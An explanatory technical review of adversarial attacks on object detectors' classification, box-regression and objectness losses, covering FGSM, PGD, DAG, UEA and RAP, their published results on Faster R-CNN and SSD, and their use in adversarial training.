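# Attacks on the classification and box-regression losses of object detectors, and their use in adversarial training

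## What are a detector's losses, and how are adversarial examples made from them?

Object detection means finding the objects in an image, drawing a rectangle around each one and naming it. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and medical imaging systems rely on it. Today's detectors are neural networks, and engineers train them by minimising a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's predictions move away from the correct answers. A detector has several losses because it has to get both the name and the position of each object right. Anyone who can compute a loss can also make tiny changes to the image that raise the loss and cause the detector to fail. The changed images are called *adversarial examples*. A defender can train the detector on them to make it harder to fool, which is called *adversarial training*.

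### From candidate boxes to true objects

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) describes a detector as a function from an image to a varying number of detections. Each detection has a probability for each object class, a probability for "background", and a box given by four numbers for its position, width and height.

Most networks produce this list by adjusting a large set of predefined rectangles, known as anchors or default boxes and called candidates here. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine candidates, in three sizes and three shapes, at each position of a grid that typically has about 2,400 positions. This gives more than 21,000 candidates per image, while a photograph in COCO, one of the standard test collections, contains about seven objects on average.

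Training therefore needs a rule for matching candidates to objects, usually based on *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If one of two identical boxes is shifted sideways by half its width, the IoU falls to a third.

Ren and colleagues count a candidate as positive if its IoU with some true box exceeds 0.7, or if no other candidate overlaps that true box more. A candidate whose IoU is below 0.3 with every true box is negative (background), and candidates that are neither positive nor negative are not used in training. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015), which describes the detector Zhang and Wang later used for their main experiments, counts as positive the best candidate for each object and every other candidate with an IoU above 0.5,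 so one object can have several positives. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) allows only one positive per object and ignores other candidates that overlap the object closely.

Under any of these rules, background candidates (negatives) far outnumber those matched to objects (positives), so training uses only some of the negatives. SSD keeps only the negatives with the highest loss, at most three for each positive. Faster R-CNN draws 256 candidates at random per image, up to half of them positive.

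Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) dropped the overlap rule in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. Their detector, DETR, makes a fixed number of predictions, and an assignment algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one of them, minimizing a total cost based on both class and box. The remaining predictions should be "no object". Because the pairing depends on the predictions, an attacker's perturbation can change it, whereas a perturbation cannot change which anchor is matched to which object, since the anchors' positions don't depend on the pixels.

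### The three losses

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the usual losses in a common notation. The *classification loss* is a cross-entropy over the set $\mathcal{O}$ of candidates that match a true object:

$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \log p_i(u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the true class of candidate $i$, and $p_i(u_i)$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. The full cross-entropy also has a term for every wrong class, but those terms are zero, so each candidate contributes only $-\log p_i(u_i)$.

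The *box-regression loss* runs over the same candidates and over the four numbers of each box:

$$L_{box} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \big[ S(z_{i,x}) + S(z_{i,y}) + S(z_{i,w}) + S(z_{i,h}) \big]$$

where each $z$ is the gap between the true and the predicted value of one number, and $S$ is the *Smooth L1* function, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$S(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} z^2 \;\text{ for } |z| < 1, \qquad S(z) = |z| - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\text{ for } |z| \ge 1$$

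Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*, chose this function because it is less sensitive to large errors than a squared error is. The errors are usually measured relative to the candidate's size. In Ren and colleagues' encoding, a horizontal error of 0.5 means that the predicted centre is off by half the anchor's width. Width and height are encoded as logarithms of their ratios to the anchor's width and height.

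The *objectness loss*, in detectors that have one, is a binary cross-entropy over all $N$ candidates, background included:

$$L_{obj} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, y_i^{obj} \log \hat{o}_i + (1 - y_i^{obj}) \log (1 - \hat{o}_i) \,\big]$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted confidence that candidate $i$ contains any object and $y_i^{obj}$ is 1 if it does.

If a candidate matches a dog and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, the classification loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. If three of the four box numbers are exact and the fourth is off by 0.5, the box-regression loss is 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. If the fourth were off by 2, the loss would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An objectness confidence of 0.9 adds about 0.11. The same confidence on a patch of empty road would give a loss of about 2.3, because the correct answer there is 0.

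Real detectors differ from these formulas in ways that affect attacks. SSD has no objectness loss. It treats background as another class, and its classification loss sums over negatives as well as positives, so an attacker who raises that loss may make the detector classify a dog as a cat, a dog as background, or a piece of road as a dog. The box-regression loss excludes background candidates because there is no true box to compare them with.

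### One-stage and two-stage detectors

A one-stage detector such as SSD or YOLOv3 predicts classes and boxes for all candidates in a single pass. Faster R-CNN has two stages. The first, the region proposal network, scores each anchor as object or not object and adjusts its box. The second assigns a class to each remaining proposal and adjusts its box again. Each stage therefore has a classification-type loss and a box-regression loss that an attacker can raise.

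| Detector | Stages | Class | Box | Object or not | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | two | cross-entropy, second stage | Smooth L1, both stages | two-class cross-entropy, first stage | Ren and colleagues |
| SSD | one | cross-entropy with a background class | Smooth L1 | no separate loss | Liu and colleagues |
| YOLOv3 | one | binary cross-entropy for each class | squared error | logistic regression | Redmon and Farhadi |
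| DETR | one | cross-entropy with a "no object" class | absolute error plus an IoU-based loss | no separate loss | Carion and colleagues |

Training minimises a weighted sum of the detector's loss terms. Liu and colleagues weight SSD's two terms equally. Ren and colleagues multiply the proposal network's box term by 10 to offset the way they average it. DETR divides the weight of its "no object" predictions by 10 because there are so many of them. An attacker who raises this same sum uses the same weights, even though the designers chose them for accuracy on ordinary images.

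### What happens at test time

Several candidates may detect the same object, so the raw output contains many near-duplicates. *Non-maximum suppression* (NMS) removes them. It keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with the most confident box that remains. Girshick runs NMS separately for each class.

NMS is not part of the losses, and Zhang and Wang remove it during training. At test time, however, it makes the final box positions depend on classification, because it uses class scores to decide which boxes to keep. If a perturbation lowers the score of a well-placed box below that of a less accurate neighbour, NMS keeps the neighbour instead, and the final position gets worse even though the perturbation changed no box prediction. Some recent detectors, including DETR, do not use NMS. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026)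 present another in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, but observe that most detectors built on convolutional networks still use NMS.

A detector's final output is usually scored by *mean average precision* (mAP). *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sets out the calculation step by step. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Only one detection can match each true object, so duplicates count as errors. The evaluator then goes through all detections of a class from most to least confident, computing *precision* (the share of detections so far that are correct) and *recall* (the share of true objects found so far). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over classes. AP50 is the score at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while COCO's score averages over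 ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

The threshold has a large effect on how harmful an attack looks. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and still count as correct at a threshold of 0.5, so an attack that shifts boxes slightly may leave AP50 unchanged but lower COCO's average considerably. The choice of score also affects comparisons between detectors that are not under attack. YOLOv3 is 3.2 points behind one version of RetinaNet in AP50 (57.9 against 61.1) but 7.8 points behind in the COCO average (33.0 against 40.8). Redmon and Farhadi complained that the stricter score rewards exact boxes at the expense of correct classes, and argued that a wrong label is a much more obvious mistake than a slightly shifted box. Bolya and colleagues argue that the importance of exact boxes depends on the application, since a robot's gripper needs the exact position,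 while a doctor who learns that a tumour exists can correct its outline by hand.

### Raising a loss

An attacker who can change an image without limit can easily defeat any detector, so researchers limit how much any single pixel value can change. They call this limit the *perturbation budget*, written ε. Zhang and Wang use a budget of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, about 3 per cent of the range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest way to spend it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image records, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Their *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises it:

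$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the network's parameters. Such small changes do so much damage, on their account, because they add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The budget stays the same as images get larger, but $n$ grows, and a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, the smaller input size for SSD, has 270,000 values.

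*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) replaces the single jump with many short ones. (The name is misleading here, since the attacker climbs.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

with step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ pulls any pixel value that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge. The attack normally starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, from which they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They worked with classifiers of small images and a single loss. Their conjecture gives no guidance on which of a detector's losses to climb.

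PGD in this form is a *white-box* attack because it requires the network's architecture and parameters. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the output, or craft the perturbation on a different network and hope it carries over. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive* attack as one built after a defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. Adaptive attacks are the hardest and most informative test of a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke or weakened all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all of the original papers had already reported their own adaptive attacks. They regard the choice of a suitable loss as the key component of any adaptive attack.

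### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues express adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, attacks each one with FGSM or PGD against the current network, and updates the parameters on the attacked images instead of the originals. Each update changes the network slightly, so the next batch needs fresh attacks. With a ten-step attack, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

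Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a half-and-half mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error rate on FGSM images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error at 86 per cent or more. Tramèr and colleagues warn that if the attack in the inner part does not reliably find adversarial examples, the trained network will not resist stronger attacks.

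A classifier has only one loss, $L$, which both the inner and outer parts use. Zhang and Wang point out that a detector can be attacked through each of its tasks and each object in the image. The outer part can still minimise the total loss, since the detector has to perform all its tasks at once, but the inner part need not raise that same total. The trainer could raise the classification loss alone, the box-regression loss alone, the objectness loss where there is one, or some combination. Zhang and Wang restrict the inner search to images that maximise the loss of one task or the other. Each choice produces different training images from the same photographs, and the trainer has to choose because running every attack on every image would multiply an already large amount of computation.

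## How do attacks on the classification branch work?

The simplest way to attack a detector's class predictions is to run PGD on the classification loss alone. Zhang and Wang do this with the usual PGD steps, using the true boxes only to match candidates to objects.

Zhang and Wang ran this plain classification attack on an SSD trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. With a budget of 8, the detector's mAP fell from 72.1 to 1.5. A budget of 2, with 20 steps, lowered it to about 4. In their example, a budget of 2 made the detector miss a horse and a person, label a roughly correct box "dining table" and detect a chair that was not there. Attacking this one loss can cause all these errors because SSD's classification loss also covers background.

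After a few steps of the plain attack, most of the gradient comes from candidates that are already fooled. A detector computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Raising a candidate's loss, $-\log p_i(u_i)$, lowers the true class's raw score with a weight of $1 - p_i(u_i)$. This weight is only 0.01 for a candidate that gives the true class a probability of 0.99, but 0.99 for a candidate that is already fooled and gives it 0.01. The imbalance hardly matters against an undefended SSD, as the 1.5 shows, but a single surviving candidate with the right class and a good box is enough to detect an object.

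### Dense adversary generation

An older attack, *dense adversary generation* (DAG), concentrates on the candidates that are still classified correctly. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* for both detection and semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class label. In both tasks a network classifies many targets in one image, and DAG attacks all of them together. The targets are pixels in segmentation and region proposals in detection, where the detector attacked is Faster R-CNN.

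The attacker first runs the detector on the clean image. The attacker then keeps only the proposals whose IoU with the closest true object is above 0.1 and for which the detector's confidence in that object's class is also above 0.1. These conditions are loose, so a box that only slightly overlaps a dog can qualify.

Each remaining proposal $t_n$ has a true label $l_n$ and receives a wrong label $l'_n$. Xie and colleagues draw a random permutation of the classes for each image, in which no class maps to itself. All the dogs in one image therefore get the same wrong label, say "cat", while dogs in the next image may get "sofa".

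The loss adds up the gaps between the two scores:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n) \big]$$

Here $f_c(X, t_n)$ is the raw score for class $c$ on proposal $t_n$ in image $X$. The attacker minimises $L$, which lowers the scores of the true labels and raises the scores of the wrong labels. Because these are raw scores, the detector's high confidence about a proposal does not by itself reduce that proposal's influence.

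At each iteration $m$, the attacker runs the classifier on the current image $X_m$ and finds the *active* proposals, those for which the true label still has the highest score. Only these contribute to the gradient:

$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in \mathcal{T}_m} \big[ \nabla_{X_m} f_{l'_n}(X_m, t_n) - \nabla_{X_m} f_{l_n}(X_m, t_n) \big]$$

where $\mathcal{T}_m$ is the set of active proposals. A proposal drops out once the detector gets it wrong, and returns if a later change to the image makes the detector classify it correctly again.

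The attacker then rescales the gradient and adds it to the image:

$$X_{m+1} = X_m + \frac{\gamma}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

The denominator is the largest absolute value in $r_m$, so the most sensitive pixel value moves by 0.5 and the others move in proportion. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every pixel value by the same amount. The loop ends when no proposal is active, or after 150 iterations in detection and 200 in segmentation.

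DAG has no perturbation budget. The attacker only clips the finished image to the range 0 to 255. Each update changes a pixel value by at most 0.5, so 150 updates could in principle change one value by 75. Actual perturbations are much smaller, because most images need fewer updates and most pixel values change by less than 0.5 each time.

Under DAG's stopping rule, a proposal stops being active when *any* wrong class overtakes the true one, so the detector may predict a different wrong class from the one the attacker assigned. This may be why later authors disagree about how to classify DAG. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) calls it the first targeted attack on detectors, meaning one that aims for a particular wrong label. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) classes it as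 an untargeted attack with random results, and Winter and colleagues list it under mislabeling. Zhang and Wang mark it as both targeted and untargeted, which fits the loss best, since one term lowers the score of the true label and the other raises the score of a chosen wrong one.

### One update with invented numbers

Suppose an image contains a dog and a car, the permutation maps "dog" to "cat" and "car" to "bus", and three proposals qualify. The scores below are invented.

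| Proposal | True label | Assigned label | Score, true | Score, assigned | Gap | Highest-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | cat | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | dog |
| B | dog | cat | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | dog |
| C | car | bus | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | train (2.4) |

Proposals A and B are active. C is not, because "train" already beats "car", even though "bus" is still behind.

Suppose the image has only two pixel values, and the gradient of "cat score minus dog score" is (3, −1) for A and (1, 2) for B. The gradients sum to (4, 1). The largest entry is 4, so the attacker multiplies the sum by 0.5/4 to get an update of (0.5, 0.125).

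If the scores respond linearly, A's gap shrinks by 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.125 = 1.375, to 2.625. B's gap shrinks by 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.75, to −0.25. The detector now classifies B as a cat, so B drops out.

The next update uses only A's gradient. The rescaled gradient is (0.5, −0.167), so the update lowers the second pixel value, which the previous update had raised to help fool B. From here on, each update shrinks A's gap by about 1.67, so the gap becomes negative after two such updates. B stays fooled because its gap keeps widening slightly in the attacker's favour. If C also stays wrong, the attack ends after three updates in total.

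### Why the proposals have to be dense

DAG guarantees errors only on the proposals it selected, so fooling all of them does not necessarily fool the detector. Faster R-CNN computes its proposals from the image, so the perturbed image produces a new set, which Xie and colleagues found the network may classify correctly.

The attacker cannot list every box, since the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels. Instead, while computing the perturbation, Xie and colleagues raised the IoU threshold for non-maximum suppression in the region proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from around 300 to around 3,000.

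A higher IoU threshold lets the surviving boxes lie closer together. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a fraction $s$ of its width, have an IoU of $(1-s)/(1+s)$. A threshold of 0.70 removes neighbours shifted by less than about 18 per cent of the width, while a threshold of 0.90 removes only those within about 5 per cent. For an object 100 pixels wide, the surviving boxes can lie 5 or 6 pixels apart instead of 18. Any new proposal is then likely to fall close to a box that the attack has already caused the detector to misclassify, and Xie and colleagues expected the error to carry over to the new proposal.

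Their measurements support this. As they raised the threshold, the mAP of two detectors under attack fell, although the attack needed more iterations. They describe the idea as a heuristic, and it offers no guarantee for any particular image.

The need to control a proposal network also limits DAG. Chow and colleagues state that it applies directly only to two-stage detectors, but Zhang and Wang report DAG results on one-stage detectors, including an mAP of 0.3 on SSD and 0.1 on YOLOv3. They presumably summed the same loss over each detector's own candidates. SSD's default boxes stay fixed when the image changes, so the attack does not have to handle new proposals there. Zhang and Wang also used signed steps and a budget of 8, so their version of DAG differs from the original in these settings as well as in the detectors it attacks.

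### What DAG does to Faster R-CNN

Xie and colleagues tested four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. Each version had a backbone, the base network that turns the image into features for the rest of the detector. Two used ZFNet and two used the 16-layer VGG network. One of each pair was trained on the 2007 images alone, and the other on the 2007 and 2012 images. The table gives the mAP of each detector under perturbations computed on itself and on the others. It also includes R-FCN, a different detector with a 101-layer ResNet backbone, which was attacked but not used to compute perturbations.

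| Perturbation computed on | ZFNet, 07 | ZFNet, 07+12 | VGG, 07 | VGG, 07+12 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean images) | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet, 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet, 07+12 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 74.68 |
| VGG, 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 74.79 |
| VGG, 07+12 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 72.78 |
| sum of both 07+12 perturbations | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 67.25 |

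Every detector's score dropped below 6 when the attacker had full access to it. The two detectors trained on more images scored lower after the attack than their counterparts. Xie and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity, but two pairs of detectors with scores this close to zero are weak evidence.

As a control, they randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation and added it back to the image. The pixel changes were just as large as before, yet no detector lost even half a point. The damage therefore comes from the perturbation's spatial pattern, not its size.

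The perturbations were also small. On a scale of 0 to 255, the root-mean-square change per pixel, with the three colour channels combined, works out at 0.4 to 0.7 for the four detectors.

The attack needed an average of 47.05 iterations for the ZFNet detector and 41.42 for the VGG detector, both trained on 2007 images. Fewer than 1 per cent of images still had active targets at the iteration limit. The stopping rule seems to have been harder to satisfy in segmentation. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) notes that an attacker rarely fools every pixel in Cityscapes street scenes, even after hundreds of iterations, and that the released DAG code stops once it has fooled 99 per cent of pixels.

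### Background as the wrong label

A detector that treats background as a class gives the attacker a way to hide objects. When "background" has the highest score on a proposal, the detector reports no object there. If the attacker assigns $l'_n$ = background to every proposal on a dog, DAG's loss becomes

$$L = \sum_{n} \big[ f_{dog}(X, t_n) - f_{background}(X, t_n) \big]$$

and an attack on classification turns into a vanishing attack. It uses the same gradients and the same loop as before. The attacker has to succeed on all the proposals around the dog, however, because non-maximum suppression needs only one survivor to report it. Mislabeling makes the same demand, which is another reason for a dense set.

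Xie and colleagues count background among the 21 classes of PASCAL VOC. If they draw the permutation uniformly, each object class has a 1 in 20 chance of being assigned "background" as its wrong label in a given image. Objects can go undetected under DAG more often than that, because a proposal is also dropped when background outscores the true class without being the assigned label. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, show five images that they attacked with DAG. Faster R-CNN detected nothing in two and gave wrong labels in the other three.

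An attacker could also create nonexistent objects by pushing background proposals towards an object class. The published version of DAG does not do this because Xie and colleagues leave background targets unchanged to keep the implementation simple. Zhang and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of attacks that relabel detected objects. Such attacks cannot be used on an image without detected objects, and they tend to fail when the desired class looks very different from the object.

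This method also can't be used on a detector such as YOLOv3, which has no background class, so the attacker has to target the objectness loss instead.

### Carrying a perturbation to another detector

The off-diagonal entries in the table above measure *transfer*, the damage a perturbation does to a detector other than the one it was computed on. Transfer is strong between detectors with the same base network. The perturbation from the ZFNet detector trained on 2007 images lowered the other ZFNet detector's score from 61.07 to 22.15. Part of this drop could come from shared training data, since both training sets include the 2007 images. Xie and colleagues tested two ZFNet detectors trained on separate images and still found large drops, from 56.03 to 25.40 in one direction and from 58.70 to 30.41 in the other.

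Perturbations have almost no effect on detectors with a different base network. Those computed on ZFNet detectors lowered the VGG detectors' scores by 2.6 to 4.5 points. Sharing a base network matters more for transfer than sharing a task. On a set of 687 images, a perturbation computed on a VGG-based segmentation network lowered the VGG detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33, while one computed on the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63.

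Xie and colleagues concluded that different architectures give rise to roughly orthogonal perturbations, so adding two of them should preserve the effect of each. The last row of the table supports this. Neither perturbation had targeted R-FCN, but they lowered its score by 3.4 and 5.3 points separately and by 10.8 points together. A shuffled version of the sum lowered it by 0.4 points, so the larger size of the combined perturbation does not explain the result.

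### A generator in place of the loop

DAG starts from scratch on every image, and Wei and colleagues measured 9.3 seconds per image. Their alternative, *Unified and Efficient Adversary* (UEA), does the slow computation in advance by training a neural network, the generator, to turn a clean image into an attacked one in a single pass.

The generator learns by minimising a sum of four losses, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell attacked images from clean ones:

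$$L_{UEA} = L_{GAN} + \alpha L_{2} + \beta L_{DAG} + \epsilon L_{Fea}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a weight, not a perturbation budget. The generative adversarial network (GAN) loss rewards the generator for fooling the discriminator, and $L_2$ penalises distance from the clean image. Together they restrain the perturbation in place of a budget, but without a hard limit. $L_{DAG}$ is Xie and colleagues' sum of score gaps, with random wrong labels, over the proposals that score at least 0.7. Wei and colleagues write the sum over all these proposals, without dropping those already misclassified.

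The remaining term, $L_{Fea}$, is meant to help the attack transfer between detectors. Faster R-CNN and SSD can both use VGG as their base network, so Wei and colleagues also attack its intermediate features. They fix a random feature map for each of two layers and train the generator to make the features VGG extracts resemble it. Attention weights concentrate this effect on the objects. A pixel's weight is the sum of the scores of the proposals that cover it, divided by the total number of proposals, so regions where many confident proposals overlap count most.

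The generator was trained on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and compared with DAG on the test images. For both attacks, Faster R-CNN was the white-box target and SSD was the black-box target.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, mAP | SSD, mAP | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | 68 | – |
| DAG | 5 | 64 | 9.3 |
| UEA | 5 | 20 | 0.01 |

At these speeds, attacking all 4,952 test images takes nearly 13 hours with DAG and under a minute with UEA, not counting the time to train the generator. Wei and colleagues wanted this speed for video, where an attacker must change many frames. On a video dataset, UEA lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 43 to 3 and SSD's from 50 to 6.

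When trained with DAG's class loss but without the feature loss, the generator still worked well against Faster R-CNN but had limited effect on SSD. So the class loss is enough to attack the detector the attacker knows, and the transfer to other detectors comes from the feature loss. DAG itself lowered SSD's score by only four points, even though the two detectors had the same type of base network, which also qualifies the transfer results of Xie and colleagues.

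Later measurements by Chow and colleagues do not support the claim that UEA matches DAG on Faster R-CNN. In their tests, DAG reduced the detector's mAP to 3.56, while UEA reduced it to 18.07. UEA's generator has to learn one rule that works for all images, whereas DAG can keep iterating on a difficult image until it succeeds. In Wei and colleagues' own examples, DAG needed one iteration for a picture of a cat and 81 for a motorbike.

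Wei and colleagues trained their fast generator against a fixed detector. Its speed would be useful in adversarial training, but a trainer would have to keep retraining it as the detector changed.

### No term for the boxes

Neither the plain classification attack nor DAG has a term for box coordinates. Chow and colleagues describe DAG's update as equivalent to using gradients from the classification loss alone, and the same is true of the part of UEA that reuses that update. If these attacks displace boxes, they do so indirectly, through the layers that classification and box regression share or through the class scores that non-maximum suppression uses.

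To find out how much an attack on the classification branch damages the boxes, an experimenter has to measure the boxes separately from their labels, because mAP depends on both. A detector that drew every box perfectly but got every label wrong would have an mAP of zero, so an mAP of 3 after DAG is compatible with almost any amount of damage to the boxes, including none.

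## How do attacks on the box-regression branch work?

A box attack runs PGD on the box-regression loss alone. Zhang and Wang used the same signed gradient steps and perturbation budget of 8 as in their classification attack. The box attack lowered the mAP of their undefended SSD from 72.1 to 0.0, while the classification attack lowered it to 1.5. Detectors trained on attacked images withstand the box attack better than the classification attack.

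### Which candidates the attack can move

Only candidates matched to a true object contribute to the gradient of the box-regression loss, so a box attack has no gradient to follow on an image without objects. It also doesn't directly optimise for false detections, such as a patch of road detected as a car, although these may occur as a side effect. The matching rule determines how many boxes the attack can shift directly. On SSD it can shift several per object. On YOLOv3, an attacker who uses the training loss shifts one box per object directly and the neighbouring boxes only indirectly. Any neighbour that keeps a good position and a high score can still detect the object.

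How hard the attack pushes a box depends on how wrong the box already is. The derivative of Smooth L1 is

$$S'(z) = z \;\text{ for } |z| < 1, \qquad S'(z) = \text{sign}(z) \;\text{ for } |z| \ge 1$$

A predicted box value that is exactly right has a derivative of zero, so it contributes nothing to the first attack step. This is one reason to start PGD from a random point. A value's influence grows with the size of its error until the error reaches 1, then stays constant. The attack pushes each value further in the direction of its error, so a box slightly to the right of the object is pushed further right. Two boxes that err in opposite directions on the same object can therefore move apart, and because they then overlap less, non-maximum suppression may keep both.

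### How far a box has to move

Small displacements do not count as errors at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If an attack shifts a predicted box 20 pixels sideways from a true box of the same size, 100 by 100 pixels, the boxes share 80 of the 120 pixel columns they cover, and the IoU is still 0.67. At 34 pixels, they share 66 of 134 columns, the IoU falls to 0.49, and the detection becomes a false positive.

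Other kinds of damage need different amounts of movement.

| Change to a 100 × 100 box | Smallest whole-pixel change that brings IoU below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| shift sideways | 34 pixels |
| shift sideways and down by equal amounts | 19 pixels each way |
| enlarge around the same centre | to 142 × 142 |
| shrink around the same centre | to 70 × 70 |

The loss is only a rough guide to these thresholds. If the anchor is also 100 pixels wide, Faster R-CNN encodes a sideways shift of 34 pixels as an error of 0.34, which gives a Smooth L1 loss of 0.058. The diagonal shift of 19 pixels each way also brings the IoU to 0.49, but its loss is only 0.036. An attacker who maximises the loss may therefore use part of the budget on box movement that hardly affects the score.

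Clean predictions are rarely exact, which helps the attacker. If a box starts 20 pixels too far right, the attacker has to shift it only another 14 pixels to push it below the IoU threshold. A stricter threshold also helps, since at an IoU of 0.7 a sideways shift of 18 pixels is enough.

### RAP and the region proposal network

In a two-stage detector an attacker can corrupt the boxes before the second stage receives them. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attack the region proposal network of Faster R-CNN in this way. Their method, RAP, minimises the sum of a label loss and a shape loss:

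$$L_{label} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \log s_j$$

$$L_{shape} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \sum_{k=1}^{4} (c_{jk} - \tau)^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the network's confidence that proposal $j$ contains an object, and $c_{j1}$ to $c_{j4}$ are the four corrections it predicts for the anchor's position and size. $z_j$ is 1 for positive proposals, which have a confidence above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with a ground-truth box, and 0 for the rest. Minimising the label loss lowers the confidence of the positive proposals. Minimising the shape loss moves their corrections towards a false target $\tau$, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000 for all four.

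At each iteration, the attacker computes the gradient of the sum, rescales it to a fixed length of 30, subtracts it from the image and clips the pixel values to the range 0 to 255. The loop ends when no positive proposals remain, after 210 iterations, or when the image becomes too distorted. Li and colleagues measure distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for smaller changes, and set a minimum of 30 decibels. Changing every pixel value by 8 gives a PSNR of almost exactly 30 decibels, and Zhang and Wang relate their own limit on pixel changes to this figure.

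Real corrections are tiny compared with the target of 100,000, so the derivative of the shape loss with respect to each one is about −200,000. The derivative of the label loss with respect to a proposal's raw score is $1 - s_j$, which is at most 0.6 for a positive proposal. Unless an implementation rescales the two terms, the shape loss will almost completely determine the direction of the update. RAP with these settings should then behave much like a pure box attack, except that it pushes every positive proposal towards larger corrections, while the plain box attack pushes each box in the direction of its existing error.

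Li and colleagues tested RAP on 3,000 COCO images, using five versions of Faster R-CNN with different base networks. The table gives mAP when the attacker computes the perturbation on the detector's own proposal network.

| Base network | IoU 0.5, clean | IoU 0.5, RAP | IoU 0.7, clean | IoU 0.7, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.2 | 5.1 | 47.3 | 3.1 |
| MobileNet | 47.1 | 11.0 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
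| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.5 | 16.8 | 53.6 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 17.3 | 54.5 | 10.6 |

Li and colleagues used Gaussian noise as a control, and it lowered no detector's score by more than about a point. Under RAP, the detectors kept between 9 and 27 per cent of their clean score at the looser threshold and between 7 and 21 per cent at the stricter threshold of 0.7. Every detector lost proportionally more at the stricter threshold, as expected if RAP displaces boxes. But the paper reports results only for the two losses together, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the shape loss.

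Faster R-CNN's second stage classifies the proposals and adjusts their boxes again, but RAP's loss has no term for this stage. The second stage may correct some of the errors in the proposals, or it may receive such poor regions that it finds no object in them. In Li and colleagues' examples, one detector missed a person, while another labelled its target correctly but drew a badly shaped box.

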